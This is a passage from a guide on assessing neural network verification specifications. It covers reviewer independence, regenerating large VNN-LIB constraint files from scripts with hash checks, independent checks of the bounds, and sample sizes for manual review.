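The constants, the test labels and the file should come from separate sources. This matters more for a reviewer's independence than who employs the reviewer. An outside assessor who reuses the developer's scaling constants will approve the wrong speed range, but even a colleague of the author will find the error by taking the constants from the flight code.

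Organisational independence matters more when the evidence calls for a judgment. After a violation, the developer can retrain the network or argue that the property was too strict, as happened with property 2. The second option is often less work, and a colleague with the same deadline may be too easily convinced by the argument. For a low-risk function, a colleague who did not write the property is probably enough. For collision avoidance, it seems reasonable to have someone outside the project approve any change that weakens a property and repeat at least the quick checks.

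### Files with thousands of constraints

An obvious objection is that nobody can review larger files this way. Alberti and colleagues say that VNN-LIB specifications grow with the network and become cumbersome to write and even more cumbersome to read and maintain. A robustness property for a 28-by-28-pixel image has 1,568 input bounds, and one for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 301,056. A project may have hundreds of such files.

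A script produced those bounds, though, and it may be only a few dozen lines long. The assessor can review the script, rerun it and compare the hashes of its output with those of the submitted files. If they match, the files came from that script and nobody has edited them since. This check requires the developer to record the script's inputs and library versions, as well as the random seed if the script picks images at random.

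Matching hashes don't reveal a wrong standard deviation in the script, so a second, separately written program should check every bound in the output. Suppose the radius is two brightness levels and the original is an 8-bit image. When the bounds are converted back to brightness levels with the deployed constants, each pixel's interval should be four levels wide, or two or three where it stops at pure black or white. If the author applied the radius after normalising with a standard deviation of 0.3081, most intervals would be about 1.2 levels wide. The program can easily check 301,056 bounds for this error, and it can also count the comparisons between classes.

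People then need to look at only a sample. Script errors tend to repeat, so any single file will show a reversed comparison in the template. Random sampling is also good at finding errors that affect a moderate share of the files. When 5 per cent are faulty, a sample of 59 includes at least one of them with a probability of

> 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

If just one file in 1,080 is wrong, the same random sample has only about a 5 per cent chance of including it, so the assessor should choose some files deliberately to cover the cases that the script treats differently. For image classifiers, these should include at least one file for each class, since a loop may skip the first or last, and some images with pure black or white pixels, where the script has to cut off the interval. For each file in the sample, the assessor can view the image beside its label and test the output condition with a known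 misclassification.

If the developer has lost the script, or someone has edited its output by hand, the assessor should ask for a new script and new verifier runs. Writing a script to generate simple bounds is usually much less work than reading 300,000 bounds.
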